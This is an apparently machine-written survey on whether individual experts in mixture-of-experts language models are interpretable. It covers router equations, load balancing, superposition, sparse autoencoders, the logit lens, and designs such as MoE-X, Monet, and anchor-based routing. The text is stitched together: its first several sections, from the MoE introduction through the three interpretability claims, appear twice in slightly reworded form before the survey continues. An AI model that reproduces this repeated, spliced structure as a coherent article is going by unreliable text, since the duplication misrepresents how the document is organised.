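# Whether expert-level interpretability persists in large mixture-of-experts models

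## Mixture-of-experts layers and the ways an expert can be interpretable

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that uses only part of itself to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). Like most current language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers that predicts the next token from a sequence of tokens. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. An MoE layer instead has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called the router selects a few of them for each token. Developers adopted the design to save computation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 37 billion of them for each token (DeepSeek, 2024).

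The design may also help with interpretability, which means working out what the parts of a trained network compute. A dense layer has no obvious parts larger than a single neuron, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An MoE layer is already divided into experts. If a person could write a short description of each expert that predicts when it runs and what it does, an auditor could inspect a large model expert by expert, without first training another network to find its parts.

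Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that MoE models are interpretable at the level of individual experts, and they suggest that models with very sparse routing may be transparent by design. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, conclude instead that each expert serves a collection of unrelated features. Both teams worked partly on OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The largest open models have hundreds of times as many, and it is unclear which account, if either, describes them.

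### One token through one layer

Each token has a vector $r$, the residual stream, which the layers successively add to. An MoE layer receives a normalised copy of it, $x$. The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix to get one score per expert. It keeps the $K$ highest of the $N$ scores, and the layer adds the weighted outputs of those $K$ experts back into the stream:

$$s = W_r x + b_r, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \mathrm{TopK}(s), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad r' = r + y$$

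Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of selected experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is its weight, which the layer computes from the scores. Unselected experts contribute nothing. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes a single linear map as the standard router in open-weight MoE models.

Inside an expert the usual computation has two steps:

$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad E_i(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

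Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of $h$ are the expert's neurons.

Take a layer with $N = 4$ and $K = 2$, and a residual stream of only two dimensions. A token arrives with $r = (0.50, 1.00)$, and the router gives the four experts the scores 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 3 score highest, so the layer runs those two. A softmax over their scores, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one, gives $g_1 = e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 0.73$ and $g_3 \approx 0.27$. Let expert 1 return $(1, 0)$ and expert 3 return $(0, 4)$. Then

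$$y = 0.73\,(1, 0) + 0.27\,(0, 4) \approx (0.73,\ 1.08), \qquad r' \approx (1.23,\ 2.08)$$

Expert 3 had the smaller weight but changed the residual stream more, because its output vector was longer. An expert selected by the router may still contribute little, so Herbst and colleagues measure an expert's activity by the length of its weighted output, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$.

Formulas for the weights vary. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) normalises over the selected experts, as in the example. Lasy and colleagues write the softmax over all $N$ experts, which would give weights of 0.61 and 0.22 here and leave the rest unused.

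**Load balancing.** Without some correction, training tends to collapse onto a few experts and leave the others undertrained. One remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty in the training objective for uneven use. Another, which *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) tested on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, leaves the objective alone and adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score when the router selects. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the rule as

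$$\mathcal{T} = \mathrm{TopK}(s_i + b_i), \qquad b_i \leftarrow b_i + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar{n} - n_i)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received, $\bar{n}$ the average over experts, and $\eta$ a small step. The bias of an underused expert creeps up until it gets more traffic. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on this method, though the survey points out that it also keeps a very weak auxiliary loss within each sequence.

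Balancing makes routing harder to interpret because it can change which experts a token goes to even when the token stays the same. In the example, a bias of 0.6 on expert 2 lifts its total to 1.1, just above expert 3, so the token now goes to experts 1 and 2. Lasy and colleagues argue that balancing also affects what each expert handles over a whole training run. A single text mostly stays on one subject, so if the penalty requires even use of the experts within a small batch of texts, the router has to spread each subject over many experts, and each expert ends up with a share of many subjects. This pressure should weaken when developers count the load over a larger batch, and according to the survey, counting this way lets some experts take more tokens from a specific domain.

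**Shared experts.** Some models add experts that run for every token, whatever the router selects. Their outputs join the sum:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n_s} E_j^{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Shared experts are meant to hold common knowledge in one place, so that the routed experts need not each store a copy. DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert per layer, while gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B have none, according to Chen and colleagues. A shared expert runs on every token, so it can't be described as one that "runs on tokens about X". A complete account of the routed experts in a model with shared experts would therefore still leave out part of each such layer's output.

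Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, keeps this outline but changes several parts. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, describes the layer. The router scores 896 experts from a 7,168-dimensional vector, passes each score through a sigmoid (which maps it to between 0 and 1), adds a correction bias and takes the top 16. The weights come from the sigmoid scores without the bias. The routed experts work on a copy of the input compressed to 3,584 dimensions and share one matrix that maps back to full width. Two shared experts work on the full vector.

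K3 also departs from the plain addition $r' = r + y$. According to Moonshot's announcement of the model (Kimi, 2026), it selectively retrieves representations from earlier layers instead of accumulating them uniformly. The methods that credit an output to a particular expert depend on the stream being a simple sum of contributions, as Herbst and colleagues stress, so anyone who applies them to K3 will have to adapt them first.

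### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens

A feature is a property of the text that a network represents, such as "this is a legal citation". A network can store more features than it has neurons or dimensions by having features share dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one of them is active with strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. The network can tolerate this interference if the three features rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions, all nearly at right angles to one another, so the interference between any two is small.

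Superposition makes neurons hard to interpret because it makes them polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts, rather than monosemantic, or responsive to only one. A researcher who looks at a polysemantic neuron in isolation might see that it fires on both court names and baking temperatures, but would learn little about what the network does with either.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a much longer vector $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from $z$. In the version that Lasy and colleagues use,

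$$z = \mathrm{Top}_m\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

where $\mathrm{Top}_m$ keeps the $m$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Since only a few entries may be active at once, each tends to settle on one recognisable feature. The price is a large training run for every layer that a researcher wants to read, and this is the expense that Herbst and colleagues hope to avoid by reading experts directly.

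The logit lens interprets an expert's output. A language model makes its prediction by multiplying the residual stream by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary token and yields one score, or logit, per token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector $v$ from the middle of the network, $\ell = v\,W_U$, and lists the tokens whose logits the vector raises most. Suppose the two-dimensional model above has three tokens: "river" with the column $(1, 0)$, a closing brace with $(0, 1)$, and "the" with $(-1, 0)$. Expert 3 contributed $(0, 1.08)$, so the lens gives logits of 0, 1.08 and 0, which means that Expert 3 promotes the closing brace.

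The same procedure shows that an expert in layer 4 of OLMoE-1B-7B promotes *patents*, *applications* and *inventor*. Lens readings from early layers are noisy because the vectors there are still far from the form the model uses for prediction, and later layers may transform them before they affect the output.

### Three claims about one expert

Calling an expert "interpretable" can mean three different things, which researchers have often conflated. The input claim is that the tokens the router sends to the expert form one concept. The neuron claim is that each neuron in the expert responds to one concept. The output claim is that the vector the expert adds to the residual stream has one effect that a person can describe, such as making a closing bracket more likely. Routing records provide evidence about the input claim, probes of individual neurons about the neuron claim, and the logit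 lens about the output claim. A *concept-aligned expert* is one for which the input claim or the output claim holds, whether or not the neuron claim does.

An expert that makes closing brackets more likely might run on a chemical formula, a line of Python and an aside in a novel. The output claim holds for this expert, but the input claim fails if "concept" means a subject. The input claim could still hold if "inside an open bracket" counts as a concept, so how strict it is depends a good deal on what counts as one. Herbst and colleagues use the name *task experts* for experts of this kind, which may receive tokens from any domain but consistently promote specific tokens.

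Their quantitative support comes from OLMoE-1B-7B. They sorted the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, using from 10 to 5,000 clusters, and measured how much the tokens each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. The difference rose sharply in late layers and was largest with 5,000 clusters. The late-layer rise is real, but I would not read too much into the comparison between cluster counts. Merging narrow clusters into broad ones can only lower a divergence of this type or leave it unchanged, so some of the gap between 10 and 5,000 clusters follows from the arithmetic.

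## Mixture-of-experts layers and the ways an expert can be interpretable

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that uses only some of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). Like most current language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers that predicts the next token from the ones before it. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. An MoE layer instead has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Developers adopted this design to save computation. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them on any one token (DeepSeek, 2024).

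The design may also help with interpretability, the effort to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. A dense layer has no obvious parts larger than a single neuron, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An MoE layer is already divided into experts. If a short description of each expert could predict when it runs and what it does, an auditor could inspect a large model one expert at a time, without first training another network to find its parts.

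Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that MoE models are interpretable at the level of individual experts, and suggest that models with very sparse routing may be transparent by design. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) conclude in *RouterInterp* that each expert serves a collection of unrelated features. Both teams' work included OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). It is unclear which account, if either, holds for a model of that size.

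### One token through one layer

Each token has a vector $r$, the residual stream, which the layers successively add to. An MoE layer receives a normalised copy of it, $x$. The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix to get one score per expert. It keeps the $K$ highest of the $N$ scores, and the layer adds the weighted outputs of those $K$ experts back into the stream:

$$s = W_r x + b_r, \qquad \mathcal{T} = \mathrm{TopK}(s), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad r' = r + y$$

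Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of selected experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is its weight, which the layer computes from the scores. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes this single linear map as the standard router in open-weight MoE models. Unselected experts contribute nothing.

Inside an expert the usual computation has two steps:

$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad E_i(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

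Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. The entries of $h$ are the expert's neurons.

Take a layer with $N = 4$ and $K = 2$, and a residual stream of only two dimensions. A token arrives with $r = (0.50, 1.00)$, and the router gives the four experts the scores 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. Experts 1 and 3 score highest, so the layer runs those two. A softmax over their scores, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one, gives $g_1 = e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 0.73$ and $g_3 \approx 0.27$. Let expert 1 return $(1, 0)$ and expert 3 return $(0, 4)$. Then

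$$y = 0.73\,(1, 0) + 0.27\,(0, 4) \approx (0.73,\ 1.08), \qquad r' \approx (1.23,\ 2.08)$$

Expert 3 had the smaller weight but changed the stream more because its output vector was longer. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure an expert's activity by the length of its weighted output, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$, which can be small even when the router selects that expert.

Papers define the weights differently. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) normalises over the selected experts, as in the example. Lasy and colleagues define the weights with a softmax over all $N$ experts, which would give 0.61 and 0.22 here.

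Without some correction, training tends to collapse onto a few experts and leave the others undertrained, so developers add load balancing. One method is an auxiliary loss, a penalty in the training objective for uneven use. Another, which *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) tested on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score when the router selects. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the rule as

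$$\mathcal{T} = \mathrm{TopK}(s_i + b_i), \qquad b_i \leftarrow b_i + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar{n} - n_i)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received, $\bar{n}$ the average over experts, and $\eta$ a small step. The bias of an underused expert creeps up until it gets more traffic. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on this method, though it also keeps a very weak auxiliary loss within each sequence.

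Balancing makes routing harder to interpret because it can change which experts receive a token even when the token stays the same. In the example, a bias of 0.6 on expert 2 lifts its total to 1.1, just above expert 3's, so the token now goes to experts 1 and 2. Lasy and colleagues argue that balancing also affects which subjects each expert handles over a whole training run. A single text mostly stays on one subject, so if the penalty requires even use of the experts within a small batch of texts, the router has to spread each subject over many experts, and each expert ends up with a share of many subjects. This pressure should weaken when developers count the load over a larger batch, and the 2026 survey notes that doing so lets some experts take more tokens from a specific domain.

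Some models also have shared experts, which run for every token whatever the router selects. Their outputs join the sum:

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{n_s} E_j^{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Shared experts are meant to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts don't each have to store a copy. DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert per layer, while two smaller models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, have none. Because a shared expert runs on every token, it can't be described as running on "tokens about X". In a layer with a shared expert, a complete account of the routed experts would still leave out part of the layer's output.

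Kimi K3 follows this outline with several changes. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, describes the layer. The router scores 896 experts from a vector of 7,168 dimensions, passes each score through a sigmoid (which squeezes it between 0 and 1), adds a correction bias and takes the top 16. It weights those experts by their sigmoid scores without the bias. The routed experts work on a copy of the input compressed to 3,584 dimensions and share one matrix that maps their output back to full width. Two shared experts work on the full vector.

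K3 also departs from the plain addition $r' = r + y$. According to the model's announcement (Kimi, 2026), it selectively retrieves representations from earlier layers instead of accumulating them uniformly. Methods that credit an output to a particular expert depend on the stream being a simple sum of contributions, so anyone who applies them to K3 will probably have to adapt them first.

### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens

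A network can store more features (properties of the text, such as "this is a legal citation") than it has neurons or dimensions. The features then share dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one of them is active with strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. The network can tolerate this interference if the three features rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, and the interference between any two is small.

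Superposition makes neurons hard to interpret. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A polysemantic neuron may fire on both court names and baking temperatures, so a researcher who looks at it in isolation learns little about what the network does with either.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a longer vector $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from $z$. In the version that Lasy and colleagues use,

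$$z = \mathrm{Top}_m\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

where $\mathrm{Top}_m$ keeps the $m$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Ideally each entry of $z$ settles on one recognisable feature. The price is a large training run for every layer that a researcher wants to read, and this is the expense that Herbst and colleagues hope to avoid by reading experts directly.

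The logit lens is a way to interpret an expert's output. A language model makes its final prediction by multiplying the residual stream by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary token and yields one score, or logit, per token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from the middle of the network, $\ell = v\,W_U$, and lists the tokens the vector promotes. Suppose the two-dimensional model above has three tokens: "river" with the column $(1, 0)$, a closing brace with $(0, 1)$, and "the" with $(-1, 0)$. Expert 3 contributed $(0, 1.08)$, so the lens gives logits of 0, 1.08 and 0, which means that the expert promotes the closing brace.

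In OLMoE-1B-7B, the same procedure shows that an expert in layer 4 promotes *patents*, *applications* and *inventor*. Lens readings from early layers are noisy because the vectors there are still far from the form the model uses to make its prediction.

### Three claims about one expert

Calling an expert "interpretable" can mean three things. The input claim is that the tokens the router sends to the expert form one concept. The neuron claim is that each neuron in the expert responds to one concept. The output claim is that the vector the expert adds to the residual stream has one effect that a person can describe. Routing records provide evidence about the input claim, probes of individual neurons about the neuron claim, and the logit lens about the output claim. A *concept-aligned expert* is one that satisfies the input claim or the output claim, whether or not it satisfies the neuron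 claim.

An expert that makes closing brackets more likely might run on a chemical formula, a line of Python and an aside in a novel. The output claim then holds, but the input claim fails if "concept" means a subject. One could argue that the inputs do share a concept, "inside an open bracket", so how strict the input claim is depends a good deal on which concepts one admits. Herbst and colleagues use the name *task experts* for experts that may receive tokens from any domain but consistently promote specific ones.

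Their quantitative support comes from OLMoE-1B-7B. They grouped the vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 narrow ones, and measured how far the tokens each expert promotes diverge from the average for its layer. The divergence rose sharply in late layers and was largest with 5,000 clusters. The rise in late layers is informative, but the gap between 10 and 5,000 clusters is weaker evidence than it looks. Merging narrow clusters into broad ones cannot increase this type of divergence, so some of the gap results from the cluster sizes alone.

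The opposite case is an expert that runs only on the word "the". Its inputs are easy to name, but its effect may be hard to describe. The next word depends on the sentence, so the expert might promote *room* in one place and *defendant* in another, and no single description would cover both.

An expert's inputs and outputs can be interpretable even when its neurons are not. For example, an expert might receive only dates and reliably promote the tokens that complete them, while each of its neurons responds to a jumble of months and centuries. Conversely, each neuron might respond to a single topic, such as Iranian provinces or the rules of role-playing games, while the expert as a whole covers a set of unrelated topics.

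The two 2026 papers disagree about that last possibility. Herbst and colleagues find that expert neurons are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and they extend this finding to whole experts by adding the premise that the router sends each expert a coherent family of inputs. Lasy and colleagues dispute that premise. They point out that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several, and they ask whether the categories in one expert resemble each other.

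To find out, they took the 20 SAE features that best predict the selection of each expert and sorted the descriptions of all features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If each expert had one subject, its 20 features would fall into a single cluster. On average they fell into 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, a model of 21 billion parameters. Random assignment would give about 16.6. So an expert's inputs are more alike than chance would produce but still cover many concepts, at least in the one layer per model that these averages describe. With 50 clusters, two fairly similar topics can land in different clusters, which raises these averages somewhat.

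Both papers' measurements could still be correct. Herbst and colleagues base their descriptions on the 20 text passages where an expert writes most strongly. An expert could have a coherent role in those passages but handle a miscellaneous mix among the other tokens routed to it.

### Four quantities behind the word "scale"

A bigger MoE model can have more total parameters, more experts per layer ($N$), sparser routing (a smaller $K/N$) or more routed layers ($L$). These changes have tended to occur together, but they don't have to.

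| Model | Developer | Total parameters (billions) | $N$ | $K$ | $K/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Allen Institute for AI | 7 | 64 | 8 | 0.125 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral AI | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 21 | 32 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 30.5 | 128 | 8 | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 | 256 | 8 | 0.031 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2,800 | 896 | 16 | 0.018 |

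The totals for OLMoE (*OLMoE* (2024)) and the full configurations of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 come from their developers' documents. Mixtral's figures come from *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025), and those for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 come from Chen and colleagues. OLMoE has 16 routed layers, gpt-oss-20b has 24 and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48. In DeepSeek-V3, 58 of the 61 layers are routed, because the first three are dense. In Kimi K3, 92 of the 93 layers are routed, according to its model card.

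In the Qwen family, these quantities don't always change together. Qwen3-235B-A22B has almost eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B, but both select 8 of 128 experts for each token. Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B has about a third as many parameters as the 235-billion model and selects 10 of 512. An apparent trend with "size" across such models could therefore be a trend with any of the four quantities.

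These quantities also affect interpretability in different ways. Total parameters limit how much a model can store, and so how many features there are to account for. $N$ is the number of experts in a layer among which the router can distribute those features. The ratio $K/N$ sets the share of tokens each expert processes. Under an even load, this is one token in 8 in OLMoE and one in 56 in K3, so a K3 expert can handle a narrower range of tokens. Whether that affects its neurons is a separate empirical question. $L$ multiplies the number of experts to describe, from 1,024 routed experts in OLMoE to 14,848 in DeepSeek-V3 and 82,432 in K3, and it lengthens the sequence of experts that a token passes through.

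$K$ also matters on its own. Mixtral's router chooses among 28 possible pairs of experts, while K3's chooses among about $7 \times 10^{33}$ possible sets of 16, and each selected expert supplies on average a sixteenth of the routed weight. With so many sets available, a function that a person would want to name may be performed by a combination of experts, even if each of them has a sensible description.

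Experts have not always shrunk as their number grew. *Efficiently Editing Mixture-of-Experts Models with Compressed Experts* (2025) reports that each OLMoE expert has three matrices of 1,024 by 2,048, which amounts to 6.3 million parameters and 1,024 neurons. A routed expert in K3 has 3,072 neurons and, by the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3*, about 33 million parameters. A single description of an expert therefore has to cover about five times as many parameters in K3 as in OLMoE.

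Herbst and colleagues lacked the memory to run DeepSeek-V3, but they expect their findings to hold there because such models use similarly sparse routing. Between Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest model they tested, and DeepSeek-V3, the ratio $K/N$ only halves, but $N$ doubles and total parameters grow 22-fold. From Qwen3-30B-A3B to K3, total parameters grow 92-fold, while the number of routed experts in the whole model grows about 13-fold. If the number of features grows at a rate comparable to the number of parameters, each expert in the larger model has to represent more unrelated features, even though it processes a smaller share of the tokens.

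## Concept-aligned experts in small models built for interpretability

The clearest examples of concept-aligned experts come from small models designed to have them. The largest of these models has 4.1 billion parameters, and the one with the most thorough causal tests has about 80 million. Their designers used more experts, smaller experts or a more readable router. The results should carry over to large models only if those models share whichever of these changes produced the alignment.

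### Width and sparsity

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first asked what makes neurons in dense networks easier to interpret. They trained eight-layer transformers on chess games written out as text. Chess is useful for this because researchers can compute the exact position after every move and check whether a neuron tracks some property of it. For each property, they took the best F1 score any neuron achieved in predicting it, then averaged these scores over all properties. F1 combines precision and recall, and a score of 1 is perfect.

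Models with wider layers scored higher. With a 512-dimensional residual stream, a model with 8,192 neurons per layer scored 0.53. A model with 2,048 neurons per layer scored only 0.45, even with an SAE that brought its total parameter count to a similar level. Keeping fewer neurons active at a time usually raised the score too, though the sparsest settings were not always the best.

An MoE layer is both wide and sparse. To see this, write the neurons of expert $i$ as $h_i$ and string the neurons of all the experts together, each multiplied by its expert's weight:

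$$z = (g_1 h_1,\ g_2 h_2,\ \dots,\ g_N h_N), \qquad y = \big[\,W_{\text{down},1}\ \ W_{\text{down},2}\ \cdots\ W_{\text{down},N}\,\big]\,z$$

The output $y$ is unchanged, because $g_i = 0$ for every unselected expert. A layer with $N$ experts of $m$ neurons each is therefore equivalent to a single feed-forward layer of $Nm$ neurons, of which at most $Km$ are active.

Inside the selected experts, however, most neurons may still be active at once. Yang and colleagues' own design, MoE-X, addresses this in two ways. Its experts use ReLU, a function that sets every negative value to exactly zero. Its router also prefers the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Counting them exactly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number by treating an expert's input weights as draws from a normal distribution. If the neurons' inputs then have mean $\mu_i$ and standard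 deviation $\sigma_i$, the expected number of active neurons is

$$m\,\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma_i)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An expert with $\mu_i/\sigma_i = -1$ would have about 16% of its neurons active, and one with a ratio of 0 would have half.

Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2, a dense model from 2019, and scores higher on interpretability than SAE-based methods. This supports the claim about neurons more than the claim about inputs, because a routing rule that favours experts with sparse activations does not specifically encourage sending tokens about one subject to the same expert.

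### Monet's 262,144 experts per layer

*MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses far more experts, with 262,144 in each layer of models that range from 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters. Storing that many separate experts would take a lot of memory. Park and colleagues calculate that even in PEER, an earlier design in which each expert has a single neuron, a million experts would take 4.3 billion parameters per layer in a model with 2,048 dimensions.

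Monet builds its experts from shared parts instead. In one version, a layer stores 512 input matrices $U_i$ and 512 output matrices $V_j$, and expert $(i, j)$ joins one of each:

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $b_i$ and $c_j$ are learned offsets. There are 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations but only 1,024 parts. All 512 experts that share $U_i$ have the same neurons and differ only in what they output when those neurons fire. A second version, which splits each expert into left and right halves, performed slightly better on benchmarks.

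The experts also have to be narrow. With 2,048 dimensions, each extra neuron per expert adds 1,024 × 2,048, or about 2.1 million, parameters to a layer. A model with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 such layers would therefore have room for fewer than 30 neurons per expert, even if its other components used no parameters.

To show what individual experts do, Park and colleagues list the tokens with the highest routing scores. One expert responds to the names of US states. Two others separate uses of the same string. Expert 54,136 responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian", and expert 48,936 responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area". The labels don't always match the lists closely. Seven of the ten top tokens for the "Bay Areas" expert are the word "Water", in names such as "South Florida Water Management District". The list for "Chemical Compounds" includes "Formula F1" and the hormones T3 and T4, so "letters that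 come before a number" might describe that expert about as well.

Deletion experiments give better evidence, because they test what the experts contribute. The team assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other subject. They then deleted all the experts for one subject and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Accuracy in the target subject fell by 5.5 percentage points for chemistry, 4.7 for biology and 0.8 for law, and by an average of 2.7 across 14 subjects. Most changes in other subjects were under two points. Accuracy had little room to fall, because the 1.4-billion-parameter versions answer about 35% of the questions correctly and guessing among four options would give 25%.

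A version trained on code gave clearer results. Deleting its Python experts cut the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 points, while other languages lost 1.1 points on average. Deleting its JavaScript experts cut the share for JavaScript by 9.1 points and for other languages by an average of 1.4. In another test, the team removed the 4.1% of experts whose selection correlated most with toxic text. The probability of a toxic continuation to a toxic prompt fell from 0.93 to 0.77, and the average benchmark score did not change.

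Each of these deletions removes a large group of experts. A subject accounts for 2.2% of Monet's experts on average, or almost 5,800 per layer. The experiments therefore show that Monet keeps some subjects and skills in separable sets of experts, but the evidence that a single expert holds a single concept is mainly the token lists.

Park and colleagues also applied their criterion to OLMoE-1B-7B and found no expert that met it for any subject. They instead deleted the most active expert for each subject, which damaged performance across many subjects. This comparison somewhat favours Monet, since an expert that is very active on chemistry may be just as active on everything else, but the absence of any qualifying expert in OLMoE is still informative.

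### Routing to the nearest anchor

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, changed the router and left the experts fairly ordinary. Each expert has a learned vector $a_i$, called its anchor, and the router scores the expert by the angle between the anchor and the token's vector:

$$s_i = \tau\,\frac{a_i \cdot x}{\lVert a_i \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert}$$

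where $\tau$ is a learned scale. An ordinary router's score also depends on the length of the expert's row in $W_r$, so an expert can score highly without pointing in nearly the same direction as the token. With anchors, a high score always means a close match in direction.

Their largest model has 559 million parameters and four layers, each with 256 experts of 512 neurons. It was trained on Wikipedia articles and runs up to four experts per token. In its second layer, separate experts handle weather systems (*tropical*, *Hurricane*, *storm*), superlatives and possessive pronouns.

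To test whether the anchors were responsible for the specialisation, Ternovtsii and Bilak trained smaller models of 295 million parameters, with 256 neurons per expert, using either anchors or an ordinary linear router. They gave three language models the ten most distinctive tokens of almost every expert and asked them to rate the tokens' coherence from 1 to 10. Across the three judges, average ratings ranged from 5.95 to 7.32 with anchors and from 5.76 to 7.20 without, and the difference was negligible for each judge. They conclude that the training recipe produces the specialisation, while anchors make it easier to inspect. This result is encouraging for large models, because most of them use linear routers.

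The same judges classified 44 to 54% of the experts as syntactic, meaning that they handle things like punctuation, suffixes and function words. They classified 18 to 37% as semantic and the rest as mixed. An expert for commas is concept-aligned, but an auditor would learn little from it about how a model handles a dangerous request.

The ratings probably also overstate coherence, because ten distinctive tokens are not a fair sample of all the tokens an expert receives. In the sentence the pair trace through one of the smaller models, "film" goes almost entirely to an expert whose top tokens include *film* and *movie*, but the main expert for "reviews" has a hyphen, *und* and a percent sign as its top tokens.

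### Experts with one output direction

In a second paper, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, reduced the expert to a single neuron. Their models have 76 to 84 million parameters and eight layers of 1,024 experts, and they learned from the same kind of Wikipedia text. Each expert has one input direction $u_i$ and one output direction $v_i$, which is why the pair call it a rank-1 expert:

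$$E_i(x) = v_i\,\mathrm{Swish}(u_i \cdot x)$$

The input token affects only the number that multiplies $v_i$, so applying the logit lens to $v_i$ once, without running any text, gives a list of promoted tokens that holds for every input on which the neuron is positive. In the two-dimensional model of the previous section, a rank-1 expert with $v = (0, 1)$ would always promote the closing brace, strongly or weakly. An expert with a second neuron that writes $(1, 0)$ could promote the brace in one sentence and "river" in the next, so no single list would describe it.

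The readout produced some very clean lists. One expert in the last layer promotes *before*, *after*, *prior* and *earlier*, and another, two layers below, promotes *London*, *Paris*, *Berlin* and *Rome*. But when the pair inspected the top ten words for all 8,192 experts, they rated only about 15% as clearly monosemantic. Another 8% respond to one kind of input and promote a different kind of output, such as a suffix after a verb stem, and 12% mostly absorb frequent tokens and tokenizer artifacts. They rated the remaining 65% as moderately polysemantic. This fits poorly with their description of rank-1 experts as "monosemantic by construction", because the design guarantees only that each expert has a single direction, which can still promote unrelated words.

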